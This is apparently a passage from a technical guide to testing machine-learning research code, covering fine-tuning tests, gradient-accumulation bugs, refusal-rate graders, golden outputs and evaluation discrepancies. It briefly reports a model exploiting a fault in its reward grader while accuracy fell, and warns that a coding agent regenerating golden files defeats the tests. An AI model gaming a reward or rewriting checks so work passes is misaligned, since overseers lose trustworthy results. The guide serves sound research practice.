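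*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Agarwal, He and Bogdan Vasilescu worked on both studies, which used the same basic design, so a weakness in that design could affect both sets of results.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The estimate for AI's own contribution is smaller, at 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Simply comparing early adopters with their colleagues at the company would have been misleading, because the adopters were already nearly two standard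 deviations more productive before they used the tools.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. From the monthly totals, this works out to about eight pull requests with human comments per developer each month before and nine afterwards, while the number without them rose from about 13 to 35.

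| | Cursor study | Company study |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 806 open-source projects | 802 developers at one company |
| Period | January 2024 to August 2025 | January 2024 to April 2026 |
| Speed | Lines added rose sharply, then returned to normal after two months | Pull requests per developer were still rising after nine months of use |
| Quality | Warnings and complexity rose | Few signs of change in reversals or follow-up fixes |

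The two studies don't conflict on quality, because code can become harder to understand without anyone reversing a change. Their results on speed do differ, most likely because many open-source developers stopped using Cursor. Projects whose developers kept updating their Cursor settings still showed a gain in speed. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, and its developers had newer models by the end. Even at the company, adoption brought a clear gain only in newer repositories, and research projects often start with new code.

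The company's steady reversal rate would give a research group little reassurance, because research code has fewer users to notice a fault. The researchers also warn that their measures miss defects and incidents and can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

Automated review may not save people much work. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI reviewers improved quality and speed. But those who used them had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of code, and some worried about relying on them too much.

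### Agreement with the experiments

The experiments and repository studies measured different things about code review. In Basili and Selby's experiment, professionals found more faults by reading code than by testing it, in a program known to contain faults. Krutauz and colleagues tested whether differences between reviews predicted which directories would have defects months later, and found that review measures barely improved their predictions. These results may not conflict, because review could catch many faults in every directory and still be a poor predictor of where the remaining ones are.

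Both kinds of study suggest that the presence of a test or a review is weak evidence of how well someone has checked the code. In Basili and Selby's experiment, people whose tests ran more of the program didn't find more faults, and many of the deep learning tests check only the form of an output. McIntosh and colleagues estimated a larger effect for reviewers' participation than for review coverage.

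The experiments also raise concerns about code review at the company. In one experiment, large, complex changes made reviewers less effective, and the company's typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines while the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Krutauz and colleagues count a review as rushed if it covers more than 200 lines an hour. Basili and Selby's professionals reviewed roughly 50 to 130 lines an hour and still missed half of the faults, so a quick approval without comment probably catches far fewer.

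## Unit, regression and golden-output tests for machine learning pipelines

Every test misses some errors, so a pass is reassuring only if the researcher knows which errors the test could have caught.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a language model to stop refusing harmless requests, then uses the refusal-rate script to compare it with the original. The training code loads example conversations, formats them as prompts and replies, passes them through the model, calculates a loss and updates the model. The script then grades the new replies and compares the two refusal rates. Any of these steps can go wrong without raising an error.

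### Data loading and prompt formatting

Language models read text as tokens, which are numbered words or parts of words. A batch is a group of examples that the model processes together. A few assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false, can check each batch as it loads.

```python
assert tokens.shape == (8, 512)                      # 8 conversations, 512 tokens each
assert tokens.min() >= 0 and tokens.max() < vocab_size
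assert not set(train_prompts) & set(test_prompts)    # no prompt in both sets
```

These lines catch a transposed array, a file from the wrong data set and a test prompt that leaked into training. They don't catch replies attached to the wrong prompts, because each value is still valid on its own. To catch those, the researcher can test an example they have already read. For instance, a test can load conversation 17 and check that the question about sharpening a knife still comes with the answer about a whetstone.

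Many researchers print a variable to see whether it looks right. Ma (2023), in *When to write tests for your data science code*, suggests turning that check into an assertion so that it repeats on every later run.

Simpler data handling can also reduce the number of tests a project needs. In *My stack for research ML projects*, a researcher who worked with brain recordings describes writing a separate loader for each data set. The loaders split the data into training and test sets inconsistently, and each loader's special cases required more tests. The researcher would now convert everything to one format first and define the split during that conversion.

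Tests of prompt formatting should check which tokens count towards the loss. Fine-tuning code usually excludes the prompt from the loss so that the model learns only to write the reply. In PyTorch, the label −100 marks a token that the loss ignores. Converting the remaining tokens back into text shows what the model will learn to write.

```python
counted = [t for t, y in zip(tokens[0], labels[0]) if y != -100]
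assert tokenizer.decode(counted) == "Use a whetstone." + end_marker
```

A model that never trains on the end marker doesn't learn when to stop. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about failed training runs, has a chapter on a masking bug that silently ruins fine-tuning. Decoding a grader's input in the same way can show whether it wrongly includes a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text before the answer.

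### The model and the loss

A language model should predict each token only from the tokens before it. If a bug lets it see later tokens, it can copy the answer during training. The loss is then very low, but the model writes poor text because there are no later tokens to copy when it generates. The researcher can test for this by changing one token and checking that the predictions for that token and all earlier ones stay the same.

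```python
a = torch.tensor([[5, 8, 2, 9, 4, 7]])
b = a.clone()
b[0, 4] = 6                                  # change the fifth token
model.eval()                                 # switch off random training behaviour
with torch.no_grad():
    before, after = model(a), model(b)
torch.testing.assert_close(before[0, :4], after[0, :4])
assert not torch.allclose(before[0, 4:], after[0, 4:])
```

The first four predictions should stay the same apart from rounding. The last line checks that later predictions change, because a model that ignored its input would otherwise pass. A similar invariance test adds padding, the filler that makes short conversations as long as the others, and checks that the predictions for the real tokens stay the same.

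Neither test checks whether the loss compares each prediction with the right token. The researcher needs an example small enough to work out by hand to check that. The usual loss for one prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the losses are 0.693 and 1.386, with a mean of 1.040.

```python
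logits = torch.log(torch.tensor([[0.50, 0.25, 0.25],
                                 [0.25, 0.50, 0.25]]))
correct = torch.tensor([0, 2])               # probabilities 0.50 and 0.25
assert abs(loss_fn(logits, correct).item() - 1.040) < 0.001
```

The function expects logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. A common mistake is to pass probabilities instead. In this example, the mistake gives 1.064, so a test with a tolerance of 0.05 would still pass.

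Hand calculations can contain mistakes too. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), a post by a member of the team behind Hugging Face's transformers library, gives the average length of a one-token and a two-token sequence as 0.75, but it is 1.5. A second person or a different method should confirm any expected value that matters.

The first loss of a training run is another quick check. A model with random weights should assign roughly equal probability to each possible answer, so its loss should start near the natural logarithm of the number of answers. That is 2.30 for ten classes and 10.82 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A much higher value may mean that the starting weights are too large. A value near zero suggests that the input contains the answer or that the loss is broken, as in the match-prediction model that started with zero loss.

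A pretrained model's initial loss should be well below 10.82. If it isn't, the program may have failed to load the pretrained weights. But the initial loss can't be used to check the labels, because an untrained model does equally badly on correct and shuffled ones.

### The training step

In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy recommends training on a single batch of as few as two examples until the loss reaches its lowest possible value. A model with enough capacity should memorise a handful of examples. If it can't, Karpathy concludes that there is a bug.

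```python
for _ in range(300):
    loss = train_step(model, batch)          # the same 8 conversations every time
assert loss < 0.01
```

The right number of steps and the final loss depend on the model, so the researcher may need to adjust both. This test catches an optimiser that never updates the weights, a learning rate that is far too low, and updates in the wrong direction, which make the loss rise. It still passes if the model can see future tokens or if the labels are wrong, because the model memorises wrong labels just as easily. *5 tips for training neural networks* notes that a single batch can miss faults that only the full data set triggers, such as running out of memory.

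The researcher should also have the trained model generate the memorised replies. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, but during generation it continues from its own output. A near-zero loss followed by garbled replies therefore points to a fault in how the program formats prompts, generates text or decides when to stop.

Karpathy also suggests training a baseline with all inputs set to zero. If a model trained on real inputs does no better, it is probably learning only which answers are common.

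### The gradient-accumulation error

A test can also compare two ways of doing the same calculation. One such comparison exposed a bug that had affected several popular training libraries for years.

Large batches often don't fit in a graphics processor's memory, so training software splits them into micro-batches. It calculates the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) for each micro-batch, adds the gradients together and updates the model once. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once.

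The faulty libraries calculated the mean loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those means. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0.

```python
mean_of_means = (4.0 + 2.0) / 2                      # 3.0
per_token = (10 * 4.0 + 90 * 2.0) / (10 + 90)        # 2.2
```

Processing the whole batch at once gives 2.2. Averaging the two micro-batch means gives 3.0, because each token in the short micro-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

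Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) made the error widely known. Unsloth, which develops fine-tuning software, credits a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Unsloth split a total batch of 16 examples in different ways, and the reported loss was always higher with more splitting.

Many people had blamed rounding, but others had found the same gap when they accumulated the gradients at higher precision. Unsloth then removed the division by the number of tokens, and all the loss curves matched, which showed that the fault was in the denominator.

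The fix is to add the losses across all micro-batches and divide once by the total number of tokens the model had to predict. The table includes a second accumulation fault, which Limozin, Durech and colleagues found in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models (*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

| Software | Fault | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | Averaged the micro-batch means | Fixed in October 2024 |
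| Hugging Face's transformers | Averaged the micro-batch means | Fix announced in October 2024 |
| verl | Averaged the micro-batch means | Fixed in November 2025 |
| OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory | Averaged the micro-batch means | Not fixed by April 2026 |
| DeepSpeed, when it keeps the optimiser in ordinary memory | Used only the first micro-batch's gradient | Developers have merged a fix |

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that its training program relied on a default loss function that didn't account for the other micro-batches. A researcher's own code can still reintroduce the fault. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Gradient accumulation*, a custom loss function has to accept the total token count, or the program divides the loss by the number of micro-batches instead.

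An equivalence test for this fault trains two copies of a model from the same weights and compares them after one update.

```python
whole = train_once(start, [examples])                 # one batch of 16
split = train_once(start, [[x] for x in examples])    # 16 micro-batches of 1
assert torch.linalg.vector_norm(whole - split) < tolerance
```

The test can catch the fault only if its examples have different lengths, because averaging the micro-batch means is correct when every micro-batch has the same number of tokens. Limozin and colleagues say the fault came from pretraining code, which never exposed it because it packs text into equal lengths.

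The test should compare the weights after the update as well as the loss. With the DeepSpeed bug, the first reported loss is right because the model calculates it before the faulty update.

The test should look for differences in both directions, because averaging the micro-batch means can make the loss too low as well as too high. Unsloth's proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every sequence has the same total loss. If a micro-batch of 90 tokens had a mean loss of 4.0 and one of 10 tokens had a mean loss of 2.0, averaging the means would give 3.0 instead of 3.8.

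An equivalence test can't reveal a fault that both versions share. The post about PyTorch compares a batch of eight with two micro-batches of four, and after the fix their losses agree to about five decimal places. But the post's published code appears to shift the target tokens by one position when it builds each batch and again inside the loss function. The model would then learn to predict the token after the next one, and the two runs would still agree.

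Of the two accumulation faults, the DeepSpeed bug lowered scores more. Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned a maths model three times in each configuration and measured its average score on six benchmarks. With both faults, it scored 48.3. Fixing only the averaging raised the score to 49.1, a gain no larger than the spread between runs. Fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. Another framework, which didn't use DeepSpeed, reached 53.8, which is evidence that the repair was correct.

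Several papers that used baselines from the affected software reported that mixing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning worked better than doing one after the other. When Limozin and colleagues repaired the baseline, the usual sequence beat the best published mixed method by 3.8 points on maths benchmarks. The bugs don't explain every comparison, since a low learning rate had weakened the baseline in one rival paper. That paper's method also remained ahead on benchmarks outside maths.

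A researcher may want to weight every token equally or every reply equally. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a five-token reply with a mean loss of 2.8 and a ten-token reply with a mean loss of 1.9. Weighting the replies equally gives 2.35, while weighting the tokens equally gives 2.2. Either choice can be valid, but it is an error to let the available memory determine the weighting. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, avoided the problem by summing the token losses without dividing, then choosing a suitable learning rate.

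### The grader in the refusal-rate script

The original refusal-rate script could count an empty reply, a failed call to the model and a real answer all as compliance. A better version gives each one its own label.

```python
def classify(reply):
    if reply is None:
        return "failed"                      # the server did not respond
    if not reply.strip():
        return "empty"                       # the model wrote nothing
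    text = reply.lower().replace("’", "'")
    return "refusal" if "i can't" in text or "i cannot" in text else "answer"
```

def parse_verdict(text):                     # for a grader that is itself a model
    verdict = text.strip().lower().rstrip(".")
    return verdict if verdict in {"refusal", "answer"} else "unparsed"

def refusal_rate(labels):
    bad = sum(x in {"failed", "empty", "unparsed"} for x in labels)
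    if bad > 0.01 * len(labels):
        raise ValueError(f"{bad} of {len(labels)} replies have no usable label")
    return labels.count("refusal") / (len(labels) - bad)
```

The second function is for a later version in which a language model does the grading. Such graders sometimes write a sentence when asked for one word, and a parser that only searches for "refusal" would misread "This is not a refusal".

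Ten short checks cover the cases that matter most.

```python
def test_classify():
    assert classify("I cannot help with that") == "refusal"
    assert classify("I can’t help with that") == "refusal"   # curly apostrophe
    assert classify("Sure, start with the blade") == "answer"
    assert classify("") == "empty"
    assert classify(None) == "failed"
```

def test_parse_verdict():
    assert parse_verdict("Refusal.") == "refusal"
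    assert parse_verdict("This is not a refusal") == "unparsed"
    assert parse_verdict("") == "unparsed"

def test_refusal_rate():
    assert refusal_rate(["refusal"] * 4 + ["answer"] * 6) == 0.4
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        refusal_rate(["refusal"] * 4 + ["answer"] * 4 + ["failed"] * 2)
```

The last check matters because ignoring failed calls can bias the refusal rate. Suppose the true rate is 40%, but the server fails on 200 of the 1,000 prompts. If the failures are random, the remaining 800 replies still give a rate of about 40%. If the failures come from a safety filter that blocks 200 prompts the model would have refused, the measured rate falls to 25%. Stopping the program when more than 1% of labels are missing keeps this error to about one percentage point.

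These tests cover only the phrases the researcher thought of. The grader still counts "I can't wait to help" as a refusal and "I'm not able to do that" as an answer. Reading a random sample of replies remains the best way to find such cases, and the researcher can then add each one to the tests.

Graders that supply the reward in reinforcement learning also need tests, because a rising reward may only mean that the model is exploiting a fault in the grader. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma also advises an early check of the code that extracts the model's answer if every reward is zero.

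### Parameter recovery for statistics

Researchers can test a statistical analysis by simulating data from parameter values they choose and checking that the analysis returns those values. This is called parameter recovery. It avoids the oracle problem because the researchers know the right answer for the simulated data.

For the comparison of two models, the researcher could set the true refusal rates at 40% and 30%.

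```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
estimates, hits = [], 0
for _ in range(1000):
    a = rng.random(1000) < 0.40              # simulated refusals, original model
    b = rng.random(1000) < 0.30              # simulated refusals, fine-tuned model
    diff, low, high = analyse(a, b)          # estimate and 95% interval
    estimates.append(diff)
    hits += low <= 0.10 <= high
assert abs(np.mean(estimates) - 0.10) < 0.003
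assert 930 <= hits <= 970
```

The first assertion checks that the estimates centre on the true difference of 10 percentage points. If the analysis swaps the two models, it returns −10 and the test fails. The second checks that the 95% intervals contain the true difference about 95% of the time. Repeating the simulation with equal rates shows how often the analysis finds a difference that doesn't exist.

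The simulated data should have the same structure as the real data. Suppose the 1,000 replies are five replies to each of 200 prompts. In the extreme case where a model always gives the same kind of reply to a prompt, there are only 200 independent observations. An analysis that assumes 1,000 will produce 95% intervals that contain the true rate only about 62% of the time. The code above can't detect this error because it simulates every reply independently.

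Similarly, the brain-imaging software that Eklund and colleagues tested would have passed a recovery test on data simulated with its bell-shaped curve, because the simulation and the analysis would have made the same false assumption.

### Golden outputs and tolerances

A golden-output test compares the code's output with that of an earlier run, so a researcher can use it without knowing the right output, which the tests described so far require. It is useful when a researcher wants to speed up or reorganise code without changing its results.

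For the refusal-rate script, the researcher should save the prompts, the replies, the label for each reply and the final rate, along with the model version, settings, library versions and code version. Individual labels matter because changes can cancel out. If an edit wrongly relabels 30 refusals as answers and 30 answers as refusals, the rate stays the same.

A golden output preserves existing mistakes, so a failed comparison may mean that someone has fixed one. The researcher should therefore read the differences before replacing the file. The apostrophe fix should change 150 labels, all from answer to refusal and all for replies with a curly apostrophe. If it changes 160, something else happened to the other ten. The test can't catch any errors if the researcher lets a script or a coding agent regenerate the file after every failure.

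It also helps to label about 50 of the saved replies by hand and keep those labels in a separate file. The program doesn't produce these labels, so they can reveal errors in the golden output itself.

How closely a new output must match the golden output depends on how it was produced. Grading saved replies involves no randomness, so every label should match exactly. Floating-point calculations need a small tolerance because computers round after each addition, which means the order of the additions can change the result. For example, Python gives 0 for (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 but 0.1 for 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20).

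The researcher can measure the rounding differences to choose a tolerance. Unsloth compared the weights after training with and without accumulation. Rounding alone produced a difference of 0.0068, while the faulty averaging produced differences of 0.0196 to 0.0286. In that experiment, a test with a tolerance of 0.01 would allow the rounding difference and catch the bug, but one with a tolerance of 0.05 would pass despite the bug. Another model or a longer run would need its own measurement.

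### When the same prompt gives different replies

Language models can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, a setting that always selects the most likely next token. The AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at this setting and received 80 different replies (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

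Thinking Machines found that a language model can give different replies to the same prompt because the server handles requests from many users together. The number of requests affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and rounding then changes the scores slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the reply. People often blame the unpredictable order in which parallel processor cores finish, but when Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication on the same processor, the result was identical every time.

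Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 replies matched. In a separate speed test, the best version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Researchers who run their own models can accept this slowdown while they test. Those who use a company's model over the internet usually can't change its server, so they should save the replies and run their exact tests on those.

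Thinking Machines warns against simply loosening the tolerance when a test fails, and its reinforcement learning experiments show why. The software that generated replies and the software that trained on them produced slightly different probabilities, and without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the company corrected for the difference or removed it.

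A test on new replies needs a tolerance based on how much results vary by chance. If each reply independently had a 40% chance of being a refusal, two runs of 1,000 would differ by more than 4.3 percentage points about 5% of the time. Differences between actual runs should usually be smaller, because many prompts get the same kind of reply every time. This test would catch the 15-point apostrophe bug but could easily miss one that affected 2% of replies. An exact test on saved replies would catch a single changed label.

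Small samples make live comparisons even less reliable. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 examples changed when the evaluation grew to 500. With 36 examples and a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way.

### Which tests suit exploratory code

The times in this table are rough estimates for someone who has written such tests before.

| Test | Time to set up | Use in exploratory code |
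|---|---|---|
| Look at the initial loss | 1 minute | Yes, whenever the code trains a model from scratch |
| Shape, range and overlap assertions | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Known examples for the grader, including empty and failed replies | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Overfit one batch | 15 minutes | Yes, before any long training run |
| Change a future token or add padding | 20 minutes | Only after changing the model's code |
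| Hand-computed loss | 20 minutes | Only for a new loss function |
| Golden output | 30 minutes, plus updates | After the idea works, before reorganising the code |
| Equivalence test for accumulation | 1 to 2 hours | Rarely, unless the training loop is new |
| Parameter recovery | 1 to 3 hours | Rarely, but worthwhile for a paper's main analysis |

The cost model supports this order. On a first probe, serious errors waste an average of two hours (0.1 × 0.2 × 100). A five-minute assertion therefore saves time overall if it catches more than about 4% of them, but a two-hour test can at best break even. On a paper's main result, errors waste an average of 54 hours, so even a two-hour test saves time overall if it catches more than about 4% of them.

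Ma accepts that the earliest exploration may not need tests, but argues that code needs them once someone bases a decision on its results. *My stack for research ML projects* describes keeping each test to a few milliseconds and not trying to cover every line. It also describes giving up on running the tests automatically after each change, because many of them needed a GPU, which would have been expensive. Testing with tiny models and batches on a CPU avoids much of that expense, but can't reveal faults that appear only on a GPU.

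Even the slower tests are worth rerunning after a library update. *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, reports a much larger loss with gradient accumulation in a version released after the 2024 fix. The report is unconfirmed, but anyone who had kept the equivalence test could have checked it within minutes.

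## Checking new code against known results

A reference result, unlike a golden output, comes from someone else's work, so new code that reproduces it has passed a test against an answer the code's author didn't supply.

This solves only part of the oracle problem, because the researcher wants to use the code on a question nobody has answered yet. Suppose the researcher first tries the refusal-rate script on a model that has a published refusal rate of 30% and always outputs straight apostrophes. The script correctly reports 30%. It then reports 25% instead of 40% for the new model, which sometimes outputs curly apostrophes. A match is good evidence only for the parts of the code that the reference result depended on.

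### A ladder of checks

The final score matters most, but starting there makes bugs hard to find because thousands of steps affect the score and a training run may take days. A researcher can do three quicker checks first.

| Check | Needed from the reference | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values on the same weights | Weights, and either code or stored values | Faults in formatting, padding or the model | Faults in training |
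| One training step | The same, plus a batch and the optimiser settings | Wrong losses, gradients or updates | Faults that appear only later in a run |
| Learning curve | Scores logged during a whole run | Wrong schedules or data order | Faults smaller than the variation between runs |
| Final score over several seeds | The published score and its spread | Any fault large enough to change the result | The location of the fault |

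For the first check, the researcher loads the reference weights into the new code, sends one batch through both programs and compares the values at several points.

```python
new.load_state_dict(convert(ref.state_dict()))       # same weights in both
a, b = trace(new, batch), trace(ref, batch)          # values after each layer
for name in ["layer_1", "layer_6", "layer_12", "logits"]:
    print(name, (a[name] - b[name]).abs().max().item())
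```

If the largest gap is 0.00001 after layer 6 and 0.8 after layer 12, the fault lies between them. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports a harmless gap. The paper reproduces OpenAI's 2020 method for teaching language models to summarise Reddit posts, in which a reward model learns which summaries people prefer and its scores then guide the language model's training. Moving the padding from one side of the text to the other changed the largest reward model's scores by only 0.0005 on average. The code above prints the maximum because differences can cancel in an average.

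The second check compares the loss, the gradients and the updated weights after one step on the same batch. It would have caught a misreading described in *OpenAI Baselines: DQN* (OpenAI, 2017). DQN is an algorithm that learns video games by predicting the future score from each possible action. Its inventors wrote that they clipped the prediction error to between −1 and 1. They had clipped the gradient, but one programmer thought they meant the loss. If the loss is half the squared error, an error of 3 gives a loss of 4.5 and a gradient of 3. Clipping the gradient reduces it to 1, whereas clipping the loss makes the loss flat at that point, so the gradient is 0 and the agent learns nothing from its worst predictions.

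Some one-step checks need no reference code. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Huang and colleagues used, divides the model's current probability for each token by its probability when the model generated the token. Before the first update, the model hasn't changed, so every ratio should be 1. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, makes these ratios differ from 1, so Huang and colleagues switched it off.

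A learning curve can reveal faults in anything that changes during training. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found that one DQN library began reducing the agent's random exploration immediately and another began later, which they think could explain why the curves rose at different speeds. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) aimed to match the learning curves of OpenAI's 2019 code for training on human preferences.

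Checking the final score requires several runs with different random seeds. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical code and settings, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms. A single run that matches or misses the published score is therefore weak evidence in reinforcement learning.

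### Early comparisons of reinforcement learning code

Different programmers have written their own versions of popular algorithms, which makes natural experiments possible. If two versions consistently give different results over many runs with the same settings, the difference must come from the code or the software around it.

In 2017, OpenAI looked at ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms and found that six had subtle bugs, which community members had spotted and the programmers had confirmed. Some bugs were mild, but others made the reported score higher than the true one. The sample is small, and six is a minimum because the other four programs may have had bugs that nobody had noticed.

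OpenAI's agent played badly at Seaquest, a game about a submarine among fish. When the researchers looked at the images the agent received, the fish were missing. A bug in OpenAI's greyscale conversion had given green the wrong weight, which erased the fish. OpenAI found most of the bugs described in its post by rereading the code several times and asking what could go wrong on each line.

Henderson and colleagues compared three versions of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. They trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, using the same network and settings each time. The table gives the average score over five runs, with its standard error.

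| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

A new algorithm that scored 1,500 on HalfCheetah could have looked much better than TRPO or clearly worse, depending on which version of TRPO the researcher downloaded. Henderson and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check that a baseline matches the original code's results before comparing anything with it. They didn't trace which details in the code caused the gaps between versions, as *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) points out, so the table doesn't show how much came from bugs and how much from deliberate choices.

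Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced some of the causes in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. PPO was a successor to TRPO, and researchers credited its higher scores to clipping, its new way of limiting updates. But the standard PPO code also contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without such additions, training at least 80 agents for each estimate.

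| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO, no additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Researchers usually compared PPO with the additions to TRPO without them. In that comparison, PPO scored 38% higher on Humanoid. When both had the additions, TRPO scored 28% higher. The additions also affected scores more than the choice of algorithm did on the other two tasks.

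Engstrom and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the additions are equal, since the 95% confidence intervals for Humanoid don't overlap. They also searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but used the standard code's combination for PPO, which may have favoured TRPO. In the acknowledgements, they thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first version of both algorithms.

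Huang and colleagues had a harder target because they used different language models from OpenAI's and couldn't expect the same scores. They instead tried to reproduce the pattern that larger models write better summaries, and they found it when they trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four seeds each. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

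The final check should include more than the training score. Two runs of the smallest models earned a higher reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran all the words together without spaces.

Huang and colleagues documented more than 20 details that a programmer might get wrong. One is the spread of the random starting weights in the reward model's last layer. OpenAI's paper gives it as 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of inputs, but its code uses 1/√(d + 1). Huang and colleagues call this a typo, though the two agree if the paper meant the variance and the code sets the standard deviation. A programmer who used the paper's figure as the standard deviation would start with weights 64 times too small in a layer with 4,096 inputs. Comparing the starting weights with those in the reference code would reveal the mistake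 in a minute.

### Five versions of PPO in 2025

Despite years of warnings, researchers kept treating different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that did so. They then trained five widely used implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five runs per game. Three implementations beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%.

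Even the three good versions differed significantly on nine games. Testing 56 games at the 5% level should produce about three false positives, so a few of the nine differences may be due to chance, but most were too large for that. On Atlantis, the original PPO code averaged about 2.1 million points and the other two each averaged about 0.9 million.

The cause was a time limit that ended every game in the other two versions after 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play, while the original let games run longer. With the same limit, the original scored about 0.85 million on Atlantis, and the gap disappeared on three of the nine games. Hundal and colleagues also tested two other differences in the code, but neither explained the gaps. They couldn't explain the gaps on the other six games, and they suspected critical bugs in the two weak versions but didn't track them down.

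They also repeated an earlier study of the best settings for another algorithm, using a different implementation. For two of the study's three conclusions, the setting that had clearly won now tied with at least one alternative. They report that these conclusions flipped, though "disappeared" would be more accurate.

Time limits can also cause an error within a single update. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that code often must distinguish a game that has ended from one that merely ran out of time. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, values the next step at 99% of the present one, and could expect 100 more points if play continued. The correct learning target at the time limit is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Code that treats the time limit as the end of the game sets the target to 1. Comparing one update with a reference would expose the error if the batch contains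 a game that ran out of time.

### How scoring changed MMLU results in 2023

Evaluation code can disagree just as badly. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and in 2023 most developers of language models reported a score on it. Users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a far lower MMLU score there than in its own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap by running three evaluation programs on the same models and questions.

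| Model | Original MMLU code | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B came first with the harness and third of these four models with the other two programs. The prompts differed slightly. For instance, only the harness put "Choices:" before the options, and it left out the line naming the subject. The programs also used different rules to decide which answer the model had chosen.

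Suppose the right answer is A, and the model's most likely next words are "The" (40%), "A" (30%) and "D" (10%).

- The original code compares only the four letters, so it picks A and marks the model right.
- HELM takes the most likely word of all, which is "The", and marks the model wrong.
- The harness compares the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text. If answer A has eight more tokens, answer D has three, and each has a probability of 50%, A gets 0.3 × 0.5⁸ = 0.001 and D gets 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.013. The harness picks D and marks the model wrong.

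The programs differed in both prompt and scoring, so the table can't show how much each contributed. The original code and HELM agreed closely despite small differences in their prompts, which suggests that scoring complete answers caused most of the discrepancy. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original code.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who maintain that harness, later compared two common question formats on a science test called ARC. Mistral-7B scored 50% with one format and 72% with the other, while Falcon-7B fell from 40% to 26%, about what guessing would give. No format suited every model. They recommend that researchers:

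- publish the exact evaluation code, or at least the full prompts, settings and rules for extracting answers
- report the uncertainty in each score
- read the model's outputs to find out why it scored well or badly
- test models in settings that resemble their real use

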